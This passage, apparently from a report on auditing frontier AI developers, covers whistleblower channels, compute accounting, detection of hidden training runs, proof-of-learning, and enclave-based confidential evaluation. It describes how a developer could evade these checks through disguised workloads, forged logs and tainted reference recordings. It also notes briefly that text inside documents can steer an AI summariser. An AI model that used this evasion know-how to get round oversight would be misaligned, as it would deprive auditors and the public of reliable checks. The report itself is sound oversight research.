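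Company policies can add to these protections. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic has gone further by telling employees that they should share information with METR unless it falls into one of the excluded categories, Hindustan Times reports. A worried engineer can rely on that instruction more easily than on a general promise of no retaliation. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

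### Reporting channels and rewards

Auditors still have to check a tip, because the employee who gave it may be mistaken or want to hurt a rival. The channel for tips should not run on company devices, where security staff could see who used it. Even a private phone is weak protection if the company can ask to look at it. Ordinary interviews protect the source well. If auditors talk to 50 people for the same length of time, the company can't easily work out who told them about the missing run.

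Rewards can help compensate staff for the risks of speaking up. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties at AAL-4 for staff who disclose unaccounted-for computing power or theft. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A voluntary audit generates no fines to fund rewards, so the company would have to set the reward money aside with a third party before the trial.

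A reward for reporting may need to be large. Suppose an engineer sees a 20% chance that reporting would cost her $2 million in shares. Her expected loss is $400,000, so an even chance of a $500,000 reward, worth $250,000 on average, isn't enough. If better protection cut the risk of losing her shares to 5%, her expected loss would fall to $100,000, and the same reward would more than cover it. Rewards can also attract false reports or tempt someone to let a problem grow before revealing it. Auditors should pay only for facts they can confirm and did not already have.

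### Inspections at short notice

Auditors who arrive with little warning see a site before anyone has prepared it for them. They can compare the jobs running on the machines with the company's schedule, or check whether the people who can open the weight storage are the ones on the access list.

Under the Additional Protocol, international nuclear inspectors generally give countries 24 hours' notice of a visit, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Even two hours can be too long for an AI audit, since an engineer can stop a job or change a setting in seconds. Auditors could ask for an immediate copy of the job list and logs when they arrive, or request one remotely.

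The sampling formula also applies to inspection dates. If a hidden run lasts 30 days, the chance that at least one inspection falls within it is about 29% with four inspections on random days of the year, and about 64% with twelve. The inspectors still have to recognise the run. They will miss anything at a site they don't know about, or in a rented data centre whose owner won't let them in.

### When the company refuses

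Brundage and colleagues cite two auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents for adverse inference. ISA 705 is international, and AS 3105 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. A refusal isn't proof of wrongdoing under either standard. Under ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence gives a qualified opinion if the possible effect is material but limited, and normally gives no opinion if it could be both material and pervasive. She needs evidence that the accounts are wrong to give an adverse opinion. Under AS 3105, she should ordinarily give no opinion if the client has significantly restricted her work.

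In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a good argument for going further. If readers assume that a hidden record is average, companies with better records gain by showing them. The records still hidden are then worse than average, so readers lower their estimate and more companies gain by disclosing. Eventually only the worst records stay hidden, so readers are right to assume that any hidden record is among the worst.

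The argument holds only if readers know that the record exists and the company loses almost nothing by disclosing it. In AI audits, a good record may contain a valuable secret, so auditors should assume the worst only after the company has refused safer ways of showing it, such as letting one vetted person read it. They also can't infer anything from the withholding of a record they don't know to ask for.

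OpenAI has accepted a weaker version of this. According to thezvi, if OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from staff, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A company with something serious to hide may still prefer an unfavourable audit report to showing the evidence. Even investigators with legal powers can't always get evidence quickly. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. A court can order the company to produce more, but an invited auditor can only report the refusal or leave.

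### What a trial can use now

Most of these methods are ready for a small trial. The staff hours below are rough estimates that assume ten minutes to retrieve each record and an hour for each interview.

| Method | Usable in a trial now? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 300 declared records | Yes | About 50 staff hours |
| Tracing bills, orders and badge logs to declared activities | Yes, though suppliers may need permission to share their copies | Several days for finance and facilities staff; auditors learn about suppliers and prices |
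| Comparing public and internal documents | Yes | Little staff time; auditors see drafts and unpublished results |
| 50 interviews chosen by the auditors | Yes, if the company drops its list of approved contacts | About 50 staff hours; less control over what auditors hear |
| Protected reporting channel | Yes, but the law doesn't clearly cover reports to auditors | Little money; a promise not to search for the source |
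| Rewards | Yes, on a small scale | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars set aside, and returned if nobody earns them |
| Short-notice inspections | Yes, at the company's own sites | Escorts, interrupted work and some security risk |
| Agreed rule on refusals | Yes | Almost nothing unless it refuses |

The company should put its promise to staff and the rule on refusals in writing before the first interview. Employees will find a promise of protection much harder to believe if the company first makes it after somebody has complained, and a company already withholding a record has little reason to agree to a penalty for doing so.

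## Accounting for computing power and training runs

Training a large model takes thousands of chips and many weeks. A company can't hide that many chips, or the time they spent working, as easily as it can delete a document. In compute accounting, auditors estimate how much computing the company's chips did in a given period, then subtract the work that the company has declared and can prove. The remainder is the most computing that could have gone into an undeclared training run.

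*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for governments that expect one another to cheat. An auditor who wants to rule out hidden training runs at AAL-3 has to do the same calculation.

### The basic sum

The amount of computing that a set of chips does is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach on average. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

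A company with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations by running them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). If the company can prove that its declared training runs and other work add up to the same number, no computation seems to be left over for undeclared work.

But the 40% is an estimate. If the chips ran at 45%, they did another 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4. An error of five percentage points could therefore hide almost two runs of that size. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and frontier runs have grown a lot since, so this calculation might still rule out a secret flagship model, but not a smaller model or a long course of further training that gives an existing model a new ability.

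To exclude a hidden run as large as GPT-4's, the auditors would have to know the utilisation to within about 2.6 percentage points and every other number exactly. In practice the declared work is uncertain too, so the limit they can report is

hidden work ≤ highest credible total − lowest credible declared work.

If the company declares 3.0 × 10^26 operations and the auditors can confirm this to within 2%, the declared work could have used as few as 2.94 × 10^26. If utilisation was as high as 45%, the total could be 3.5 × 10^26, so up to 5.6 × 10^25 operations could be hidden.

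### Listing the chips

A company with something to hide has no reason to overstate how many chips it has, because it would have to explain what the extra ones were doing. Auditors should therefore focus on finding chips missing from the company's list. They can compare the list with the manufacturer's deliveries, invoices from server builders and the power supply of each site. They should also visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample, since a new chip listed as an old one would have a higher peak speed than the list indicates.

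At 40% utilisation, about 6,400 of the chips in the example could perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 in 90 days. The list can therefore miss no more than about 6% of the chips, even if everything else is perfect. Renting 6,400 chips for that long would take about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An auditor who reads the accounts should notice a bill that large, but a partner that supplies computing in return for shares may never send one.

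Rented chips are in some ways easier to check, because their owner keeps independent records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that cloud providers already record which chips a customer used, for how many hours, how they were connected, and how much power and network capacity they drew. If a customer splits a run among several clouds, each provider sees only its own part. The developer's auditors can add the parts together, but only if they know about every account, including those that subsidiaries or contractors opened.

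Auditors may need permission from a foreign government or a local landlord to enter a data centre abroad. If they can't get it, they should count all the computation the chips there could have done as unexplained. At 50% utilisation, 5,000 chips could do about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so one modest site that auditors can't enter could use up the whole margin for unexplained computation.

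Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, for which they suggest whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed tracking specialised chips through the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number unnoticed. Invited auditors can talk to staff, but they have no intelligence service and no register of every chip sold, so they can honestly rule out a large hidden run only on the chips they knew about.

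### Why utilisation is so uncertain

Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the engineers' skill.

Different ways of counting operations add to the confusion. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations come from recalculation, but the total alone doesn't distinguish them from a second, undeclared run.

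One way around this is to count hours instead of operations. The auditors record how long each chip was active and calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken competent engineers. This can make an honest company look guilty. If its chips ran at 40% utilisation and the auditors assume that 50% was achievable, the declared work explains only 80% of the chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 operations in the remaining fifth, almost four times GPT-4's total.

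Baker and colleagues suggest helping the company reach the assumed efficiency. That may suit a treaty, but an auditor who has tuned a company's training software is no longer a fully independent judge of how well the software runs.

Auditors could also try to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, but the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the most energy-intensive operations tested on an NVIDIA A100 chip used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of differences in number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). An auditor who sees only the total energy use can't tell whether the chips did many operations or fewer that each used more energy.

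Even with the declared number format confirmed, they could construct a run that used the same energy as an honest one while hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. They calculated that no run could hide more than 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

If the auditors can also re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed and make some favourable assumptions about the hidden work, the limit falls to 5.9%. Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the clock speed, and nobody has shown that the 5.9% limit holds for all 100,000 chips in the example. Even if it did, it would leave room for 4.6 × 10^25 operations, so auditors who rely on energy totals still couldn't rule out a hidden training run as large as GPT-4's.

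### Recognising training by its pattern

Auditors can learn more from the timing of power use than from the total. Training alternates between heavy calculation and pauses in which chips exchange results or update the model, so its power use rises and falls in a pattern that most other computing work lacks.

NVIDIA chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A more basic weakness is that the audited company's own software reads the counters and could report false numbers.

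An auditor can avoid this by clamping her own sensor around the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did so with one H200 chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. (Inference means running a finished model to answer requests.)

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a different approach, which suits an audit better because the auditor doesn't need to guess in advance how somebody might disguise a training run. Kimpson recorded a chip's supply current while it did the work its operator had declared, then flagged anything that didn't match. The check caught all 188 hidden training episodes in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the test used a single chip and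 a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

The check depends on the reference recording. If the auditors leave out a kind of declared work, they will usually get so many alarms that they notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, later training can go undetected. Auditors can test the monitor by giving it a known training job, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some bad references. Auditors should supervise the recording themselves and repeat it on dates they choose.

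Sensors on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole facility (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise they found, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing. However, the power data came from a simulation, and non-AI work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

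### Checking the work that the company declares

A company could hide a training run by overstating how much computing power its other work used, so that the totals still matched. Auditors therefore need evidence that the declared runs took place and were as large as the company says.

Signed logs are the cheapest evidence. Whenever a job starts or stops, the company's scheduling software records the time, the chips used and the job's purpose. Each day the company sends the auditors a short digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone later edits an entry. Auditors can therefore detect whether the company rewrote the log after they asked a question, but not whether an entry was already false when the fingerprint was made.

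Auditors can repeat some of the training to look for false entries. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training from two different random starting points leads to different and equally valid results, so auditors can't expect to get the same model by repeating a whole run. But if the company saved the model partway through and recorded the data that came next, repeating a few steps from that point should give nearly the same result every time.

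Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. The developer stores checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), the training data used between them, fingerprints of that data, and the training settings. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, θ_i, applies the declared training rule g to the recorded data x_i, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The entry passes if

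d(θ_(i+1), g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and ε is the difference the verifier will tolerate, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) restates the rule.

The protocol is useful only if forging a log takes at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon disputed that it meets this condition, including in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Any tolerance wide enough to allow honest rounding errors also leaves some room for forgery.

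Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added two defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that set the model's starting point and the order of its data, so it can't choose convenient ones afterwards. The verifier also tests a checkpoint on the data listed in the log immediately before it, because models briefly do better on examples they have just seen. If the checkpoint shows no such improvement, the log is probably false. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

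Baker and colleagues think these defences are strong but warn that they rely on rules of thumb and limited experiments, so somebody may find a new attack. The defences also didn't explicitly cover deceptive training code. In much reinforcement learning, the model generates data during training, so the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. This gap is serious in 2026, when METR's assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

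### What re-running costs

If the company in the example saves a checkpoint every hour, a 90-day run has 2,160 segments. Re-running 22 of them takes about 1% of the original computing power. This sample has a 90% chance of including at least one forgery if someone has forged a tenth of the segments, but only a 20% chance if they have forged 1%.

On 100,000 chips, those 22 hours come to 2.2 million chip-hours, or $4.4 million at $2 an hour. Brundage and colleagues expect a year of high-assurance auditing to cost about that much. With more frequent checkpoints, each segment would take less computation to check, but the company would have to store more checkpoints. Baker and colleagues recommend checking a small sample and also running tests that need little computation on every segment, because a forged log may contain only a few points where the pieces don't fit together.

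Chips also round numbers in slightly different ways, so auditors who rerun an honest company's computation may get a slightly different result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem by exactly reproducing the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. If results must match exactly, a forger can't hide changes within a margin allowed for rounding. However, ordinary processors are much slower than AI chips, so auditors could use this method only for small samples. It also doesn't cover everything that happens when thousands of chips train one model together.

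A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can take much less computation, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one that certifies the finished model, not each training step, so it can't confirm how much computing the run took.

### Inference and spare capacity

Chips that answer customers' requests are harder to account for than chips that train models, because demand varies during the day and the company needs spare capacity for busy hours. If half of the 100,000 chips do this work, raising their average utilisation by five percentage points would add about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A low-priority training job run in quiet hours could cause that increase without slowing responses to customers.

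Auditors can use the number of tokens the model read and wrote to estimate how much computation the declared work took. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses. To check that the company didn't invent the requests, auditors can re-run a random sample and compare the answers. Random variation in inference can make the answers differ, but Baker and colleagues think engineers can control it at low cost. They also advise auditors to look for requests that the company has counted more than once. Customers' prompts are private, so the comparison should run on a secured machine that gives auditors only the results.

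Reinforcement learning makes inference harder to separate from training. The model produces a huge number of answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. A sensor might correctly label most of this work as inference while the company trains a dangerous new ability into the model. Auditors should therefore require the company to declare what each batch of answers was for, and check whether the company later used any of them to update a model.

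### Getting the hardware to sign

The checks would be easier if the chips produced records that the company couldn't alter. Hardware attestation already does a small part of this. When a machine starts in a protected mode, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that an outsider can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that covers several linked chips and encrypts the traffic between them.

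Attestation shows an auditor what software was present at launch, but not how many operations the chip went on to do or for what purpose, unless the attested software records these reliably. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that the chip would need meters for clock cycles or other signs of activity. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read such meters. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software occasionally save snapshots of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could later match to declared runs.

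A more ambitious design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would use a secure device built into or attached to the chip to check each job against agreed rules and issue a signed receipt. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain how a company could use these receipts to show that none of its jobs contributed to a forbidden run, and that together the jobs used the full capacity of its data centres. This would largely remove the guesswork about utilisation. Baker and colleagues say that some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware, so a developer could not use those in a trial starting this year.

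Network monitoring is closer to practical use. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so devices on the cables between them could show which chips are working together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device at the boundary of the data centre that captures all network traffic entering or leaving. The device wouldn't stop a hidden training run, but it would make the finished model harder to get out of the building. Auditors would still have to check for other ways to move data in or out, such as a wireless transmitter or a person carrying a hard drive.

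### A trial on one cluster

A developer could test most of this now on a cluster of 1,000 chips for 30 days. The auditors should choose the cluster at random from the company's list. The cluster should have a mixture of training, inference and idle time.

Before the 30 days begin, the auditors count the chips, fit their own power meters to the servers and supervise the reference recordings. The company then declares each job before it starts and sends a fingerprint of its logs every day. The auditors re-run a random sample of training segments and customer requests on a few machines set aside for them. They also agree in advance on what range of utilisation is credible for each kind of job.

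Meanwhile, a separate team plants 60 undeclared training jobs, each lasting a day, and seals the list as it would for planted records. Twenty of the jobs use 1% of the cluster, twenty use 3% and twenty use 10%. Together they take about 9% of the month's computing, but little of it needs to be wasted, because the jobs can be real work that the company leaves off the declaration. Some of the jobs should run alongside inference, where the totals are least informative.

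False alarms could overwhelm the auditors. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 82,000 in a month. That rate comes from a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. Auditors can investigate far fewer alarms by responding only when several connected chips trigger them together, which would still catch a large run but might miss the ten-chip jobs.

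The trial report should give at least the following figures.

| Figure | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of chips, peak speed and hours, with the source of each | They can repeat the sum |
| Range of utilisation for each kind of job | It usually contributes most of the uncertainty |
| Share of capacity that declared work doesn't explain, and the largest hidden run that would fit | This is the main result |
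| Planted jobs found at each size, with confidence intervals | It shows how small a hidden job the method can detect |
| False alarms per week, and the hours spent on each | It shows whether the method could work on a whole fleet |
| Segments and requests re-run, how many matched, and the tolerance allowed | It shows how much of the declared work the auditors confirmed |
| Hours when a meter or log wasn't working | A hidden job could have run then |
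| Cost in chip-hours and staff time, and any slowdown | Other developers will ask |

A reasonable target is to leave less than 2.6% of the cluster's peak capacity unexplained, since 2.6% of the capacity of 100,000 chips over 90 days is about the compute used to train GPT-4. If the auditors meet the target, they could state that no undeclared job above a given size ran on these 1,000 chips during the 30 days. If they miss it, the table should show whether better meters, more frequent checkpoints or a narrower range of utilisation would help most.

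## Testing confidential models and data without exposing them

Power meters and job logs reveal little about how a model works, but other audit evidence is far more sensitive. Auditors also have secrets to protect. If a developer learns their test questions, it can train its next model on them, and a good score will then show only that the model has seen the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the task of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy".

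Test questions can leak by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. An auditor who queries a model through the company's interface sends her questions to the company in plain text, and she can't easily check a promise that nobody will store them. If she asks for a copy of the weights instead, the company has to trust her not to lose it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say high-stakes outside evaluations used to require this trade-off. They work for Google, which has since tried a way to avoid it.

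The table lists the main ways to protect both sides, from the simplest to the most technical. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read them.

| Method | Who sees what | What they have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vetted auditors in a monitored room** | Auditors see the original records; the company can see which ones they open | The auditors keep the secrets; the company doesn't exploit what it observes | Vetting, and an escort's time (about 160 hours for a four-week trial) |
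| **Clean team** | Two or three people see the originals; the lead auditors see only their conclusions | The clean team is honest and competent | Vetting, and pay for people who can't work for a rival afterwards |
| **Splitting the material** | Each auditor sees one part | The auditors don't pool their notes; no important contradiction lies between the parts | More auditors and slower work |
| **AI summaries** | Auditors see summaries or short answers; the company may see their questions | The tool leaves out nothing important | Little computing; staff time to check samples |
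| **Secure enclave** | Each side sees only the results that both agreed to release | The chipmaker, the enclave's software and whoever has physical control of the machine | Little extra computing for simple tests; weeks or months of code review |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | The auditor learns that a statement is true; the company usually sees her test questions | The cryptography and the software that produces the proof | Specialist engineers, and much more computing than the test itself |

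### Rooms, clean teams and divided material

American patent cases use a well-tested version of the monitored room. Under the model order of the federal court in Northern California, one side's experts read the other side's source code in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection. The order lets the owner watch them, but only to make sure nobody copies the code. Experts who have seen it can't work on related patent applications until two years after the case ends. OpenAI's on-site arrangements for its assessors are similar, and a trial agreement could limit the purpose of monitoring as the court's order does.

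Clean teams come from mergers. Two rivals planning to merge may not be allowed to see each other's prices and customer lists until the deal closes, so they appoint a few people, often outside consultants, to study both sets of data and pass on only combined results. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which part of the audit team reads certain material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The lead auditors then sign a conclusion that rests partly on evidence they haven't seen. They can reduce the risk of relying on that evidence by choosing two clean-team members from different organisations and asking each for a separate answer before the two discuss it.

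Splitting the material among auditors limits what any one of them could leak, but it also hides contradictions. Suppose the evidence consists of training data, training logs, test results and internal messages. Any two of these could contradict each other, so there are six pairs to compare. Two auditors who each take two kinds of evidence can compare only two of those pairs. Six auditors could cover every pair, but each would see half of the material. Splitting works best where the claims don't depend on one another. For example, the person who checks how the company stores its weights doesn't need to see the training data.

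### AI tools that summarise sensitive records

Brundage and colleagues also propose AI tools that summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. A tool on the company's own servers could read 50,000 internal messages and tell the auditors whether any mention a skipped review. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally for using a capable AI model as the trusted go-between for problems that cryptography can't yet handle. The design limits what goes into and out of the model, which keeps no memory of earlier jobs.

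Both sides have to trust the model that acts as go-between. If the company supplies its own, the auditors rely on a product of the organisation they are auditing. An openly available model that both sides can test beforehand is a better choice, even if it is less capable. It may still leave something out, as the AI agents did in the Hugging Face investigation, and text in the documents can influence a summary, whether or not anyone intended it to. One cleared person should compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

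Short answers can also reveal more than they seem to. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one value out of about a million, so an auditor allowed to ask any question could work out a model's exact size without seeing the number. The company can prevent this by approving each question, but then it learns what the auditor is looking for.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, uses a similar approval process in its open-source system PySyft. An outside researcher writes code against a made-up copy of the data, the owner reviews the code, and PySyft runs it on the real data and returns the result. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with OpenMined to let a third party investigate a non-public training dataset this way. In *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, four outside researchers queried user data from LinkedIn and Dailymotion. PySyft protected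 individual users with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result that one person's record makes almost no difference to it. That suits a study of millions of users but would be a poor choice for an audit looking for one missing review, because the noise is meant to hide that kind of detail.

### How a secure enclave protects both sides

An enclave can hide the auditor's questions as well as the company's model. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that the machine's owner can't read. It also signs a fingerprint of the loaded software (the same hardware attestation used in compute accounting). Each side checks this fingerprint against the software it expects. After both confirm that it matches, the company sends in the model and the auditor sends in her test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result that both sides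 agreed to share, and shuts down.

The two sides must therefore agree on the software, which is difficult if the company's code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the auditor knows, without reading the hidden code, that it can't copy her questions to the company.

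OpenMined first tried enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of the CAMEL-bio biology dataset in place of its confidential tests. PySyft ran the evaluation in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 chip on Microsoft's cloud. With everybody on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% of the time reaching agreement, and they had far less to negotiate than they would with confidential models and tests.

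The trial showed that two organisations could complete the process, but not that it works at frontier scale or that either side would risk anything valuable on it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial missed its central milestone because both the model and the data were public. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which no frontier developer would accept. Even the largest version of GPT-2, the model tested, has only 1.5 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would need at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights. Many enclaves would then have to work together, and somebody watching the timing of their encrypted traffic might learn about the model's design.

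### Google's trial with a real model

In August 2026 Google announced a trial in which both the model weights and the test prompts were real secrets. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, with prompts that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them, while Google kept the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

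This is an advance on 2024, but the paper by Trask and colleagues reports gaps in the protection. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the model from open-source parts in the time they had, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so AVERI had to place some trust in the company it was hiding its questions from.

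The trial used a single H100, and AVERI could only send prompts and read answers, as an ordinary user can. For such queries, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found less than 1% added delay with a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs on an H100. Deeper access adds more overhead. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38% for tools that read a model's internals inside an enclave. The choice of chip matters much more. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) used an enclave on ordinary processors, which made benchmarks 21.7 times as expensive as running them on an unprotected AI chip.

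Checking the enclave itself is likely to cost more than the computing. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system for processing users' data privately in the cloud. At an assumed $2,000 a day, that is $200,000, or at least a third of what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, though many audits could share one review. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes 28 issues in another enclave system, eight of them serious. One was that the fingerprint didn't cover some settings that affected how the software ran, so a correct fingerprint wasn't enough to show that the system was safe. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, commissioned a review before relying on the system, and auditors should insist on a review before relying on an enclave.

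Physical control is another weak point. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of AI models, does not try to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. This exclusion is common, and reasonable if a neutral party owns the building. It is much less reasonable at AAL-4, where auditors suspect the company of deception and the machine may be in the company's own data centre.

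### Sealed answers and zero-knowledge proofs

The auditor also can't tell from an enclave whether the company loaded the right model. The company could load a safer version than the one customers use. It can address this suspicion with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a piece of data without revealing it and allows the company to prove facts about that data later.

A small example shows how both work. Suppose a company has six training runs and three review panels. Nine pairs of runs share engineers, and a rule requires the runs in each pair to go to different panels. The company wants to prove that it followed the rule without revealing which panel reviewed which run.

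The company first renames the panels A, B and C in a random order. For each run, it takes the panel's letter, adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. It sends the six fingerprints to the auditor as its commitments. She can't work back from a fingerprint to the letter, and the company can't find a different letter that gives the same fingerprint. Without the random number, she could compute the fingerprints of A, B and C and see which one matched.

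The auditor now picks one of the nine pairs, and the company reveals the letters and random numbers for those two runs. She checks them against the fingerprints and sees two different letters. Because the company chose the letters at random, she learns only that the panels differ. The company then renames the panels, makes new commitments, and lets her pick again. If the sealed list breaks the rule for even one pair, she has at least a one-in-nine chance of noticing in each round. The chance that a bad list goes undetected for 100 rounds is at most (8/9)^100, or about 1 in 130,000. She still doesn't know which panel reviewed any run, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

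With a language model, the company commits to the weights and then proves that those weights produce a given output from a given input. In *zkLLMPoT*, the company must commit to the weights before the auditor reveals her test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. But the company must see the questions to compute the proof, so she can't safely reuse them on a later model.

### How long the proofs take

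A company that waits until an answer is finished could in principle use a system called zkLLM to prove all of it in one pass. For a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, this would take under a quarter of an hour, plus the time to commit to the weights. The speed that *Sable* (2026) gives for zkLLM implies that one pass through the model, which takes 803 seconds, covers about 2,000 tokens. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate of 18 days for the same proof, which multiplies the 803 seconds by 2,000.

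Newer measurements vary enormously. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) used ordinary processors, whereas *Sable* used a fast graphics chip. *Sable* compares its results with those of FlashProve, another recent system. The times in the last two rows follow from the speeds *Sable* gives.

| Source | What the researchers proved | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
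| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, 16 tokens | 104, 222 and 526 seconds | Very small models and inputs |
| *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | A model with 0.27 billion parameters | About one second per token | Very small model |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Parts of a 13-billion-parameter model, 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Leaves out some of the model's operations |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | About 16 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens | Doesn't yet hide the weights |
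| FlashProve, as *Sable* reports it | A larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | About 0.56 seconds per 1,000 tokens for each billion parameters in use | Short inputs, up to 1,024 tokens |

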